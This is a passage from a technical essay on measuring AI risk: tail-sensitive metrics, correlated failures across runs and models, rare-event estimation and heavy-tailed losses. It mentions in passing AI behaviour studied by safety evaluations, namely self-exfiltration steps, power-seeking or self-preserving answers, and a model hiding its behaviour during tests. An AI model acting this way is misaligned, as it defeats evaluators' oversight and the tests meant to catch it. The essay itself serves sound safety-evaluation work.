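| K_0.05 | 2,750 | 2,750 | 55,034 | 99,862 |
| Log-survival score | 1.0005 | 1.0005 | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |

The sum of the K_0.05 scores is too low by a factor of 20 with the possible flaw and by a factor of 36 if all runs fail together. The sum of the log-survival scores instead overstates the risk. It implies a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the true chance is 1% with the possible flaw and 0.1% if all runs fail together.

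Tail bounds on the total fail too. For independent runs, the Chernoff bound limited the probability of a total above 662 to at most 0.1%. With the possible flaw, that probability is about 1%, because a flawed model almost certainly causes at least seven catastrophes in 1,000 runs.

An evaluator can still use K_a by adding the scores separately for each version of the model. A run of the flawed model has a K_0.05 of 55.1, so 1,000 runs score 55,126, while the sound model scores 0. The two totals then combine to

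(1/0.05) · log(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(0.05 × 55,126)) ≈ 55,034.

This calculation is exact, but it requires a probability that the model has the flaw, which is a judgement about the model rather than about any single run.

### How similar are repeated runs?

Researchers have measured how often an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, usually with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between repeats of the same task. It is 1 if every repeat of a task gives the same result, and about 0 if repeats are no more alike than runs on different tasks.

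*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of agent tasks, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval and factual accuracy. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark for scientific discovery, ran four of its agents three times on the same problems. The correlation was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for Gemini on 80 problems, and 0.45 for GPT and 0.55 for Claude on a set of 20.

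Such correlations make an agent much more likely to fail every attempt at a task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 19.3% of the attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have failed all five on about 34% of the tasks, but it did so on 63 of the 87, or 72%. The correlation between attempts at the same task was 0.78, so five attempts gave about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.78) = 1.2 independent ones.

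The pattern is even stronger in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 computer-use tasks. Astra succeeded every time on 42 tasks, four times on two and never on the other six. Independent attempts with the same overall failure rate of 12.8% would almost never produce even one task with five failures.

These studies count unfinished tasks, not harm. Their correlations come from repeating the same tasks, so an evaluator can avoid those correlations by drawing a new task at random for each run. But runs will still be correlated if the evaluator is uncertain about a flaw that affects the model on all tasks, because every run depends on that same flaw.

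### Do different models fail independently?

Using several models, or having one model check another, would reduce the risk of joint failure if their errors were independent. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their errors, the probability that both err is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both err in 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent and in about 2.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Whatever the correlation, both err in at most 5% of cases.

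Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study how often two models both accept the same false claim. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a checker from a different developer therefore offers weak protection if the checker makes many errors of its own.

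Larger groups of models also fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Measured against the majority view of 100 people, each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair, but they were all wrong on 51. Kohli estimated that the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

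Some of these shared errors may be due to ambiguous sentences, since a third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most. Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, but that is with the pairs sorted into just three levels of difficulty. With ten levels, the figure is 13.5%.

Different models also often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of such questions, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time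 on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### Why pairwise correlation isn't enough

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 questions, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on just 17 questions (the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted runs from 1.7 to 3.4). The cause is also uncertain, since a wrong answer key would also make every model fail at once.

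Josef Chen also proves, more generally, that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails. In the running example, the correlation between any two runs is about 0.10 with the possible flaw. That correlation and each run's 0.001 probability of failure would stay the same if, instead, all 1,000 runs failed together with a probability of about one in 10,000 and otherwise each failed independently with a probability of about 0.0009.

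| Event in 1,000 runs | Possible flaw | Rare joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| At least one catastrophe | 1% | 59% |
| Total loss above 662 | 1% | 0.014% |
| All 1,000 runs fail | Practically 0 | 0.01% |

An evaluator who reports only a failure rate and a pairwise correlation can't distinguish these two cases, although K_0.05 of the total is 55,034 in one and about 99,800 in the other.

### Metrics that add without independence

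A monotone metric that is additive for all pairs of losses, including dependent ones, can only be the expectation, so this stronger requirement does not avoid the problem. Mu and colleagues call this result well known and cite a 1970 work by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

The running example shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely cases, and each of the 1,000 runs fails in a different one. Each run still loses 100 with probability 0.001, but exactly one run fails in every case, so the total loss is always 100. Additivity then requires the 1,000 identical scores to sum to 100, so each must be 0.1. K_0.05 correctly scores the total at 100, but its scores for the separate runs sum to 2,750.

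The same argument works for any loss whose values correspond to equally likely cases, and monotonicity extends it to other bounded losses. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) gives a different proof, which shows that the metric must be a weighted sum of the losses in each case. The weights must be equal because swapping two equally likely cases doesn't change the distribution.

In the example, no two runs ever fail in the same case. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) proves that additivity for losses that move in opposite directions implies additivity for all losses. So an evaluator who gives up additivity only for runs that tend to fail together still can't keep a tail-sensitive metric.

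Additivity for all uncorrelated losses is also too strong a requirement. Uncorrelated losses satisfy E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y], which is a weaker condition than independence. For example, let X be 0, 20 or 40 in three equally likely cases, and let Y be 20, 0 and 20 in the same cases. X and Y are uncorrelated, but their K_0.05 scores sum to 41.4, while the K_0.05 score of X + Y is 42.8.

Mu and colleagues note that on a finite probability space, the expectation is the only monotone metric that is additive for uncorrelated losses. This follows from a geometric result by Chambers and Echenique (2019). *Spherical Preferences* treats an uncertain loss as a point with one coordinate for each case. If the cases are equally likely and the losses have an expectation of zero, "uncorrelated" means "perpendicular". The paper shows that if adding a step perpendicular to two points never changes their order,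 a continuous ranking must use either a weighted sum of the coordinates or the distance from some centre. The variance ranks by distance and is additive for uncorrelated losses. But a ranking by distance isn't monotone, because a growing loss can first approach the centre and then move away from it.

Percentile-based metrics are additive for losses that rise and fall together. Suppose the severity of one hidden flaw determines every loss, and no loss falls as the severity rises. Then each loss reaches its 95th percentile at the 95th percentile of severity, and so does the total. VaR is therefore additive for these losses, and so are CVaR and every other weighted average of percentiles.

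CVaR is additive under a weaker condition than this. Huang (2026), in *Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics*, shows that for bounded losses, CVaR at 95% is additive exactly when there is an event of probability 5% in which every loss is at least as large as it is outside the event. With the possible flaw, the 1% of cases where the model is flawed and any other 4% of cases together form such an event. CVaR of the total is therefore exactly 2,000, even though the flawed model's runs fail independently of one another.

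One shared worst event is not enough to make VaR additive. With the possible flaw, VaR at 99.95% is 100 for each run, so the individual VaRs sum to 100,000, but the VaR of the total is only about 11,600. Huang shows that VaR is additive only if the runs share their worst events at percentiles below VaR's own and arbitrarily close to it.

Few monotone metrics are additive both for independent losses and for losses that rise and fall together. A loss and an exact copy of it rise and fall together, so the metric would have to double whenever the loss doubles. Among monotone metrics on bounded losses that are additive for independent losses, only weighted averages of the smallest possible loss, the expected loss and the largest possible loss have this property.

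### A single perfect hedge

A hedge offsets a loss Z with an equal gain, −Z, so that the total is certain to be 0. In *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean*, Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues (2021) consider convex metrics, for which a blend of two losses never scores more than the same blend of their scores. They also assume a mild form of continuity and that adding a fixed loss changes the score by a proportional amount. Suppose such a metric is linear along even one uncertain loss Z, so that mZ scores m times as much as Z for every positive or negative m, and the scores of Z and −Z therefore cancel. Then the metric must be the expectation.

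Because the metric depends only on the distribution of a loss, the proof can extend linearity along Z to every loss with the same distribution as Z. Sums and multiples of those losses can approximate any other loss, so the metric must be linear everywhere. It must therefore be the expectation, which is the only linear metric that depends on the distribution alone.

CVaR meets all of Bellini and colleagues' conditions except linearity. At the 95% level, the catastrophe run scores 2, and the matching gain of 100 with probability 0.001 scores 0 because its worst 5% of cases contain no gain. The two scores sum to 2, but the combined score is 0 because the gain fully offsets the loss.

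### Adding failure probabilities

Evaluators can add failure probabilities under any dependence if they only need an upper limit. Let N be the number of runs that fail, and let p₁, …, pₙ be their failure probabilities. Whenever at least one run fails, N is at least 1, so

P(at least one failure) ≤ E[N] = p₁ + … + pₙ.

This is the union bound. It holds no matter how the runs depend on each other, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations.

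For ten catastrophe runs, each with a 0.1% chance of failure, the bound on the probability that at least one fails is 1%. The true probability is 0.996% if the runs are independent and 0.1% if they all fail together. When failures are rare, the bound is therefore only slightly higher than the probability under independence, even though it holds for every kind of dependence. For 1,000 catastrophe runs, however, the probabilities sum to 1, so the bound is useless.

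Dependence between runs matters much more for a limit on the total loss. For non-negative losses, the expectation alone gives P(L ≥ t) ≤ E[L]/t, where L is the total. With an expected total of 100 and a permitted probability of 0.1%, the limit is 100,000, compared with 662 for independent runs. Without information about the dependence, no lower limit is safe, because the total reaches 100,000 with probability 0.1% if all runs fail together.

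Banerjee and Raju use the union bound in CENTRY to keep the risks from a system's datasets, hardware and models within their separate limits over T future steps. The operator chooses δ, the maximum probability that at least one limit is broken during those steps. The simplest rule gives each component δ/(3T) at each step, so the 3T shares sum to δ. For δ = 1% and 1,000 steps, each share is about 3.3 in a million. Banerjee and Raju also allow unequal shares, which can be more efficient when the operator knows where the risk is concentrated.

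The guarantee holds even when the components or steps are dependent, as long as the probabilities are accurate. If the monitor's estimates could be too low by up to ε, each estimate has to stay below δ/(3T) − ε. In this example, even an error of four in a million would make that requirement impossible to meet.

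## What can evaluation and incident data say about the tail?

Evaluation data can put an upper bound on how often an AI system fails, but not on how far a loss could exceed the largest one observed. Evaluators can learn about rare failures by running more tests, sampling more efficiently or extrapolating. The size of the worst losses is harder to study, and most of the evidence on it comes from fields other than AI. Yet that size determines which theorem about monotone additive metrics applies.

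### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of 100. A test of 1,000 independent runs will show no failure 90% of the time. When it shows none, the "plug-in" estimate of K_0.05, calculated from the observed losses, is 0, while the true value is 0.29.

A test with no failures still supports an upper limit on the failure probability. If each run fails with probability p, all 1,000 runs pass with probability (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.003. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 0.003, and K_0.05 may be as high as 7.3, which is 25 times its true value. Lowering the limit on K_0.05 to the true value of 0.29 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has only a 5% chance of passing that test.

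The plug-in estimate is also too low on average. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) traces this to the logarithm in K_a, which makes a shortfall of failures in a test lower the estimate more than an equal excess raises it. If we test the catastrophe run, which loses 100 with probability 0.001, in batches of 1,000, the average estimate of K_0.05 is 2.60, while the true value is 2.75. For K_0.1, the average is about 22 and the true value is 31.4.

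Sadana and colleagues correct for this by fitting a distribution with a separate component for the tail. They then simulate new data sets from it to see how far the plug-in estimate usually falls short. But fitting the distribution requires some large losses, so the correction can't help an evaluator whose 1,000 runs all ended with a loss of 0.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

An evaluator learns more from each prompt by estimating its probability of failure than by recording a single pass or fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability: the chance that a model's response to a given prompt shows the unwanted behavior. They use it to forecast three quantities for a deployment with n prompts:

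- **Worst-query risk:** the largest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- **Behavior frequency:** the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.
- **Aggregate risk:** the probability of at least one unwanted response if the model answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Converted to a log-survival score, the aggregate risk adds up over the prompts.

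Jones and colleagues use what they call the Gumbel-tail method to forecast prompts more dangerous than any in the test. They convert each elicitation probability p into the score −log(−log p), which rises with p, and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples, predicts a nearly straight line for many distributions. They extend that line to rarer prompts.

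For example, suppose the most dangerous 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and if the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the group of prompts becomes ten times smaller. The most dangerous 0.01% should then have probabilities of at least 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the most dangerous 0.001% should have at least 1.7%.

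Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst-query risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method with one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which they call log-normal. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten:

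| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. But 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far off. Overestimating risk is better than underestimating it in a safety test, and the Gumbel-tail method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

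Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to measure but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts. When no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average.

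In all these experiments, the test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution, whereas real attackers adapt to the model. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, but real deployments can be millions of times larger than the test. The error also depended heavily on how the tail was modelled. The two methods used the same test data and differed only in their tail model, yet for behavior frequency one was off by a factor of about 6 and the other by a factor of several thousand.

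### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Estimating a very small elicitation probability by brute force takes thousands of responses per prompt. Angell and colleagues, whose 10,000 responses per request exposed many rare failures, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw responses from a deliberately unsafe variant of the model and then correct for the change. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving response x and q(x) is the variant's, the estimate from k responses is

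(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response with probability 0.0001 and the variant does so with probability 0.2. Among 500 responses from the variant, about 100 are harmful. Weighting each of these by 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 gives an estimate of 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability. Five hundred responses from the original model would usually contain no harmful ones.

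Angell and colleagues make the variant by adding a vector to the model's activations. They calculate this vector from the difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples. If the vector is too large, the variant produces harmful text that the original would almost never produce, so they blend the variant with the original or switch back to the original after the first few words. On 313 harmful requests, the estimates generally agreed with those from brute force while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

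The savings let them study how much wording matters. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving a harmful response was about one in 8 million, but it was 28% for the rewrite most likely to produce one. The failure probability for a single prompt therefore shows little about the risk from people who ask for the same thing in other words.

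Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst prompt in a new set. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and predicted the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewrites of nearly every request in both sets, and the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the one used to estimate F. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

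Importance sampling can fail without warning when the unsafe variant misses a kind of failure. Suppose half of the original model's harmful responses are of a type that the variant almost never produces. Most estimates will then be about half the true value. If one such response turns up, its weight p/q is very large and the estimate jumps far above the true value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and notes that it can make an estimate collapse even though the variant produces many more failures than the original model.

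Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without using a second one. They pause at intervals and shift the remaining budget towards the unfinished responses that look most likely to end in the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also splits a rare event into stages and multiplies the conditional probabilities, so three stages at 1% each give one in a million. The paper targets probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, and proposes a way to grade such estimates that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

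All these methods need to find some failures. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is about estimating the probability of a catastrophe when nobody can find an input that causes one. In its example, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, assuming independence gives an estimate of 0.01^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰, but the probability would be 1% if they were always active together. In its experiments, the center had not yet done better than importance sampling.

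### Spending a test budget on the worst runs

CVaR depends on how often runs fail and how bad the worst ones are, so estimating it from full runs takes a lot of testing. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* shows how to use a limited amount of testing better when the evaluator can restart an agent from any chosen state. The evaluator first tests every state equally in a short pilot, then uses the results to estimate how much the uncertainty about each state affects the final CVaR. The evaluator then runs most of the remaining tests from the states with the largest effect.

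The gain can be large even when outcomes have the same average and variance in every situation. In one theoretical example, the agent is equally likely to face any of ten such situations, but only one can produce outcomes below the cutoff for the worst 10%. Allocating tests ideally gives an estimate with a tenth of the mean squared error of testing all ten equally.

The method is again weakest when the pilot misses a rare bad outcome, because it then neglects the state that matters. This happened in simulations based on stored language-model answers to 50 hard multiple-choice questions, where the agents reviewed their own answers several times. With six model calls per run, the method's mean squared error was higher than that of equal testing for two of the six models, by factors of 1.38 and 1.77. A more cautious version, which allocates half of the budget according to how often the agent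 visits each state, reduced the error to between 6% and 9% of the equal-testing error for all six models.

Aiming tests at the tail doesn't help when failures are so rare that CVaR follows the mean. The financial questions in the study were close to this case, and a similar method aimed at the mean was more accurate on them in 15 of 16 settings. An evaluator who worries about a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe and reports CVaR at 90% or 95% therefore gains little from tail-specific sampling and mainly needs a better estimate of the failure rate.

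### Certifying a task with several steps

Some harmful tasks, such as an AI agent setting up its own server and copying itself there, require several steps in a row. Evaluators often test each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared state just before it. If every attempt fails, they still need to determine how many attempts at the whole task those failures can provide evidence about.

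Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the answer depends heavily on what the agent loses when it fails. They use a published test in which two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. The goal is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%:

| After a failed step, the agent | Attempts the record covers |
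|---|---|
| Goes back to the beginning | 169 (185 with a computer-assisted proof) |
| Keeps all its progress | 10 |

An attempt here means one try at one step. We can reproduce these figures from the 40 failures. If all four steps had the same success probability p, the probability of 40 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^40, which is 2.5% at p = 0.088. An agent that goes back to the beginning after each failure needs four successes in a row. A run of four can end at any of B − 3 points in B attempts, so the agent's chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which reaches 1% just beyond B = 169. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance of getting them in 11 attempts is slightly above 1%.

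Testing the steps of a task separately can take far fewer trials than testing only the complete task. Suppose the chance of any completion in a million attempts must be at most one in 10,000. Showing this by testing only the complete task would take about 37 billion failed trials. The step-by-step approach used by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues needs about 1,200 if the agent always goes back to the beginning, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress.

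These savings come from multiplying the steps' success probabilities, which requires a strong assumption. After every possible history, the agent's chance of passing the next step must be no higher than its chance from the prepared state. The test doesn't check this. Suppose that in 1% of deployments the agent has found a trick that makes every step succeed, and otherwise every step fails. Each step then succeeds in 1% of separate tests, but two steps in a row also succeed 1% of the time, not the 0.01% that multiplying gives. The guarantee also assumes that the agent can't bypass a step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work finding that step-by-step estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

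### How heavy is the tail of harm?

The methods described so far estimate how often something bad happens. To choose a metric, the evaluator also needs to know how large the losses can be. A monotone additive metric can weight large losses more heavily if losses are bounded, but not if it has to give every heavy-tailed loss a finite score.

Data on losses from AI are scarce. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports more than 1,000 cases in the AI Incident Database, but describes severity in grades such as "endurable" and "crushing", which cannot be added up. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, finds signs that incidents per unit of use are becoming rarer while the largest losses are growing. It forecasts that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers make little effort to control extreme risks, but this forecast is not an estimate of the tail.

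Other work assumes a heavy tail or derives one from theory. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) studies the conditions under which sudden jumps in an AI system's behavior lead to heavy-tailed harm, and notes the lack of empirical data. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) borrows a loss distribution from a similar activity without AI, then lets a small share ε of losses come from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts can choose ε and how heavy the tail is. With any ε above zero, the entropic metrics that weight large losses more become infinite, so choosing this model already rules them out.

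Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that AI risk is fat-tailed, so safety research must limit the worst outcomes and not just report averages. The argument rests on possible, irreversible harms, such as losing control of advanced AI, and on the possibility that a model hides its behavior during tests. These are good reasons to take extreme losses seriously, but they don't establish a heavy tail in the mathematical sense, because a distribution with a tiny chance of an enormous but fixed loss is still bounded.

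The nearest large body of data concerns cyber incidents. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fits a lognormal distribution with a median loss of $108,000 and an average of $16.8 million. The average is about 160 times the median and higher than 90% of all losses. A lognormal tail is too heavy for K_a with any positive a. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds that losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly look like draws from a distribution with an infinite mean.

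Researchers have found similar tails for other disasters. In a power law, the probability of a loss above x falls roughly like x^(−α) for large x, and the expectation is infinite if the tail exponent α is 1 or less. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect these estimates of α:

| Losses | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Operational losses at banks | 0.7 to 1.2 |
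| Wildfire suppression costs in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Some windstorm losses | about 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Whether AI losses resemble these is a matter of judgement. Cyber incidents are probably the closest comparison for AI agents with access to computer systems, because one flaw can affect many organizations at once. A chatbot's wrong answer to a single customer seems much less likely to spread.

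### The reply that all harm is finite

Losses are limited by how much money and how many people there are in the world, so their expectation can't truly be infinite. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that models with an infinite expectation often fit the data better over the observed range, and that cutting off the tail can give unstable or misleading results.

Pandemics show that a limit can exist without being visible in data. No disease can kill more people than are alive, but *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) finds that past death tolls look like draws from a distribution with an infinite expectation, because none came close enough to the limit to reveal it. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) disputes the shape of the tail, finding that a power law is an acceptable alternative to a lognormal distribution only for the 21 largest epidemics.

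If the upper limit on losses is known, analysts can use it to estimate a finite average. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) transform the bounded scale into an unbounded one, fit the tail there, and convert the result back. The world's population is a natural limit for pandemic deaths, but the right limit for damage from an AI agent is much less clear.

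Estimates of how often extreme incidents happen depend heavily on the tail exponent. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), a study of cyber insurance claims, identified more than 150 incidents from 2020 to 2024 that each hit several organizations. It used the number of victims as a stand-in for economic loss. A power law with a tail exponent of 0.74 fitted the data well, which makes an incident ten times as large about 5.5 times as rare. The study estimates that an incident 100 times as large as the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in the data, happens about every 206 years. But across 10,000 resamples of the data, this estimate had a standard deviation of 621 years.

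Henderson and colleagues consider the risk insurable, since a loss of $200 billion every two centuries is no worse than losses from natural disasters. But with an exponent below 1, the expected loss depends on where the tail ends. They estimate that MOVEit cost $2 billion and expect an incident of at least that size about every 4.2 years. If no incident could cost more than $200 billion, such incidents would cost about $4.7 billion a year on average. With a limit of $20 trillion, the same power law gives an average of about $18.7 billion a year. The expected loss is still far less sensitive to this limit than K_a is when a is large.

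The reply that all harm is finite thus answers the mathematical objection to tail-sensitive metrics, but it doesn't give evaluators the cap they need to calculate these metrics.

### Why more data can't settle the shape

Even the observed part of a tail is hard to classify. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal distribution or a power law that falls off faster at large sizes, and both fitted slightly better than the pure power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) simulated data from power laws and lognormal distributions and found that analysts would confuse the two uncomfortably often in moderate-sized samples. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) examined quantities such as hurricane wind speeds and wildfire sizes, and did not find strong support for a power law in any of them.

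Telling an exponential tail from a power law can be just as difficult, yet the difference determines whether K_a is finite for any positive a. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) compared eight statistical tests on simulated samples. With 200 observations, the tests almost always detected a power law with an exponent of about 2, but detected one with an exponent of about 10 only 22% to 33% of the time.

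Larger samples improve estimates of the part of the tail they reach, but no sample can show how losses are distributed beyond the largest one observed. Suppose a statistical test applied to 1,000 runs correctly classifies some bounded loss as bounded 95% of the time. Now change the system so that each run has a one in 100,000 chance of drawing its loss from a power law with an infinite expectation. In 99% of tests, none of the 1,000 runs draws from the power law, and the data look exactly as before. The test therefore still classifies the loss as bounded at least 94% of the time, even though the expected loss is now infinite. The same argument holds for a million runs if the chance per run is one in 100 million.

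What 1,000 independent runs do establish, with 95% confidence, is that at most about 0.3% of future runs under the same conditions will exceed the largest loss seen. This holds for any loss distribution. The runs put no limit on how far a future loss can exceed it. If all 1,000 runs ended with a loss of 0, the highest scores compatible with that limit depend on the assumed cap:

| Assumed largest loss | Expectation | K_0.001 | K_0.05 |
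|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 884 |
| 10,000 | 30 | 4,203 | 9,884 |

The clean record is the same in every row. An evaluator who reports only the plug-in estimate would write 0 in all nine cells.

VaR and the log-survival score avoid this problem, but only because they ignore the size of the largest losses. Chen and Wang recommend methods based on ranking losses whenever the expectation may be infinite.

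*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends reporting a tail measure only if there is a defensible loss distribution. Otherwise, it recommends describing stress scenarios, such as the failure of a component that many systems share, and giving bounds. For K_a, this could mean reporting a table like the one above.

Developers can also impose a cap instead of estimating one. If an agent can issue refunds only from an account that holds $500, its refunds cannot cost more than $500, whatever the test data show. Such a cap limits only the harm done through the restricted channel. The same agent might still leak customer data, and the account balance does not limit that loss.
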